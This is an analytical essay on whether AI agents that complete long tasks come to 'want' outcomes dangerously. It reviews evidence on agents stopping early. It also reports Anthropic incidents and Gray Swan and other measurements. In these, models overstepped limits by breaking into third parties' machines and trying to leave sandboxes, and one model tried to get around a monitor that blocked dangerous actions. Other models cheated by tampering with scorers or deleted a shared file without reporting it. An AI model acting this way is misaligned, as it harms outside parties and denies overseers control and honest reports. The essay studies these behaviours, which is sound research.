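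To have a 50% chance of finishing a task with 20 obstacles, an agent needs about a 96.6% chance of recovering from each one, or 98.3% if there are 40. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* offers preliminary evidence that this skill matters. Models' scores on a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with their scores on the software benchmark SWE-bench. But more capable models do better on most tests, so the correlation doesn't show that adaptability is what enables models to finish long tasks.

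Soares calls his point almost tautological, and given his definition it nearly is. By itself it implies little danger, since customers want an agent that keeps working until it finishes the job it was given. The danger depends on two further claims, for which he admits he offers even less argument. The first is that an AI need not want what its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people came to want good meals and admiring friends, and they invented birth control. The second is that an AI skilled at removing obstacles will treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

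### Replies to the argument

Most critics who replied to the post disputed that this kind of wanting leads to danger. Some argued that a system may steer only within its assigned task. A chess program plans well, but it does nothing if its opponent tips over the board, because its search covers only positions in the game. Soares counts chess as a mild case of wanting, so his definition includes systems that threaten nobody. The best answer is that a chess program is harmless because it deals only with a board. An agent that looks after a company's computers has to take account of people, permissions and perhaps the server it runs on, and any of these can get in its way.

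A more serious objection is that the target may come from the user's instructions. A model that can work out the best way to achieve X can usually do the same for Y, so the user can change what it pursues by changing the prompt. Critics accused Soares of mixing two meanings of "want". In the first, any system that finishes a long task wanted to finish it, by definition. In the second, a system holds on to a goal that its users cannot change or test for. The usual arguments about AI risk depend on the second meaning. Defenders replied that a system can want something even if users control what it wants, and that whether they will keep control is a separate question. This reply supports the title of the post, but the claim about danger still depends mostly on the analogy with evolution.

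Soares argued elsewhere that reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out a full plan in advance, so something must keep replanning during the work. Critics answered that a user can simply ask the model again whenever something changes. This would work, but each question takes the user's time, and Gwern's economic argument suggests that people will automate the asking. The model and the software that prompts it would then steer towards an outcome together, even if the model had no lasting goal of its own.

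Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed in 2019 that very capable AI could be built as many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. None would need a long-term goal. For instance, separate services could design a chip, simulate it and look for faults, and each would stop when its part was done. METR's long tasks are a hard case for this approach, because METR doesn't count work as long if it splits easily into independent parts. A person or a program also has to notice when one service's failure has spoiled another's work, and then change the plan. If a person does this, it takes up their attention. If a program does it, the program needs the long-term target that the services lack, though developers would then have only one component to watch for dangerous goals.

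A later review of Soares's post adds that an agent can want to finish a task and also want to act with integrity, as people often do. If the desire for integrity is strong enough, the agent acts on it whenever the two conflict. Soares's argument doesn't rule this out, so how agents behave when finishing a task conflicts with a limit is partly an empirical question.

### Agents that stop early

Capable agents often stop while they could still improve their results, which suggests that long tasks don't require a strong drive towards the best outcome. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, studied 665 runs by seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of the runs, the agent stopped by itself, typically after about a third of the time allowed, and nearly always with a message that the work was complete. When other runs of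 the same model on the same task had a similar score at that point and continued, they gained an average of 4.8 more points out of 100 by the deadline.

Persistence and skill also didn't always go together. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro typically used only 21% of the time they were allowed. Of the seven models, they gained the fewest points per hour allowed but the most per hour worked. Stopping early raises a model's hourly rate because progress is fastest at the start, but both models were still in the top three when Zheng and colleagues compared all the models over the same early period.

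A graph of average score against time therefore mixes persistence with progress. At any moment, the average rate of improvement equals the share of runs still working multiplied by the average rate among those runs. Between the early and late parts of the time limit, the overall rate fell from 79.7 to 9.1 points per full time limit, while the share still working fell from 81% to 44%. On a logarithmic scale, the agents' departure accounts for

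ln(0.81/0.44) / ln(79.7/9.1) ≈ 0.28,

or 28% of the slowdown. The rest came from slower progress by agents that carried on.

Software can supply some of the persistence that agents lack. Zheng and colleagues cite Infrathon, a benchmark on which researchers used a program to keep agents working after the agents had declared the job complete. Scores rose by 7% to 25% in three runs, but the researchers had selected those runs, so the typical gain may be smaller. From their own recorded data, Zheng and colleagues estimated that starting a fresh run whenever an agent quit and keeping the best result would add 4.4 points.

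By Soares's definition, a model combined with a program that prompts it to continue wants the outcome more than the model alone does, because the combination overcomes more obstacles. For safety, though, the source of the persistence matters a great deal. An operator can delete the program without the model's cooperation, but a drive trained into the model stays with it in every task. Persistence from outside the model therefore seems a poor example of the kind of wanting that the danger claim concerns, though it can still cause harm if the model has no acceptable way to continue.

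### Recklessness in Anthropic's tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' computer systems. Each model was doing a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to find a hidden piece of information on a test machine. Each was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The incidents spanned seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours. In three of the incidents, the model turned to real systems after its assigned target had become unreachable or a long search of it had failed. This looks like the steering around obstacles that Soares describes.

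One of these agents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally cut off its own target, recognised that it could no longer do the task, and tried to end the session. The command failed because of another configuration error. The agent tried seven more times during the run, but it also kept searching and got into a third party's machine. Anthropic later replayed a different model's run from around the point where its target had shut down, this time with a working way to quit without penalty. The model quit every time within four turns. When replayed from a later point, where it was already considering whether the internet it had reached was real, it quit only 40% of the time within ten turns. Some of the persistence in these incidents therefore came from exercises that gave the agent no working way to quit.

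Claude Mythos 5 fits Soares's account better. It repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation and carried on. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, while the model had clearly recognised only about 1% during the original run. When the evidence was made stronger, the model admitted possible harm more often but did not stop. In a small number of replays with an automatic monitor that blocked dangerous actions, it often tried similar actions to get around the block, which is close to treating a safety measure as one more obstacle. Yet when Anthropic inserted a plain statement that a system was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one instead.

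Anthropic found no sign that the agents in any of the incidents had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. The incidents are good evidence that pursuing an assigned task can lead an agent to cross limits its users would expect it to respect. They give little support to the stronger claim that agents acquire lasting goals of their own.

Another Anthropic experiment bears on the objection that users control the target. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder about which systems were in scope was the last thing it had read, 55% of the time after one more turn of its own activity, and 40% after three. Instructions did redirect the agent, but their effect faded quickly. In a long run, much more activity can separate an instruction from the action it was meant to prevent, so this is the nearest thing in the assessment to evidence about task length. But the longest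 gap tested was three turns, not many hours, and the model was already misbehaving when the test began.

Anthropic also built two simulations to compare its models. In one, the only solution to a hacking exercise was outside the permitted systems. In the other, agents had coding tasks they could not finish without probing or breaking out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted to leave the sandbox |
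|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 is the most capable of these models, but it never tried to leave the sandbox. If ability alone made models push past boundaries, it should have been among the worst. Anthropic suspects that the main cause of this behaviour is training on flawed tasks that reward cheating, and that removing such tasks helped its newer models. The percentages in the hacking exercise are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

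### How often agents cheat

The security startup Gray Swan tested models from a wider range of developers. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, also from Google, cheated in 62.8% (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. One agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

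GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models available and cheated least, which shows that a very capable agent can have a low rate of cheating, at least in scenarios like these. The reviewer of Soares's post describes inventive solutions and cheating as results of the same ability, but if ability were all that mattered, the strongest agents would cheat most. Strong agents may cheat less partly because they can more often do the work honestly, and some may recognise that they are being tested.

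Training probably explains much of the difference in how often models cheat. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating on its cybersecurity tests to be "substantially shaped" by training techniques, not by raw capability alone. The institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

Instructions and teammates' behaviour can also greatly change how often models cheat, without the tasks being made longer. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Listing the forbidden behaviour and warning of automatic failure cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that 94% of agents that rarely cheated alone cheated after seeing a teammate's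 cheat accepted.

Rare cheating on small tasks would be reassuring about larger ones if models that cheat on small tasks also tend to cheat on larger ones. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that they do, and Anthropic has some evidence for it. A version of Opus 4.8 that the company had trained to be more willing to cheat carried out a simulated attack on another company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight normal models did so. Because the experiment changed the model's training, it is better evidence about causes than a ranking of finished models.

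Gray Swan's figures cannot show the effect of task length, because every model faced the same scenarios. Longer tasks therefore do not explain why Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats so much more than GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's incidents cannot show the effect either. All the runs were long, and Anthropic chose them because something had gone wrong, so there is no comparable group of short runs.

A higher rate of harm on long tasks could mean that agents become more driven as they work, or only that they meet more obstacles. Suppose an agent crosses a forbidden boundary at 2% of the obstacles it meets, however long it has been working. Its risk of crossing at least once is then 2% on a task with one obstacle and about 33% on a task with 20, though it is no more driven at the end than at the start. Researchers could separate the two explanations by placing the same obstacle in the first hour of some runs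 and the twentieth hour of others.
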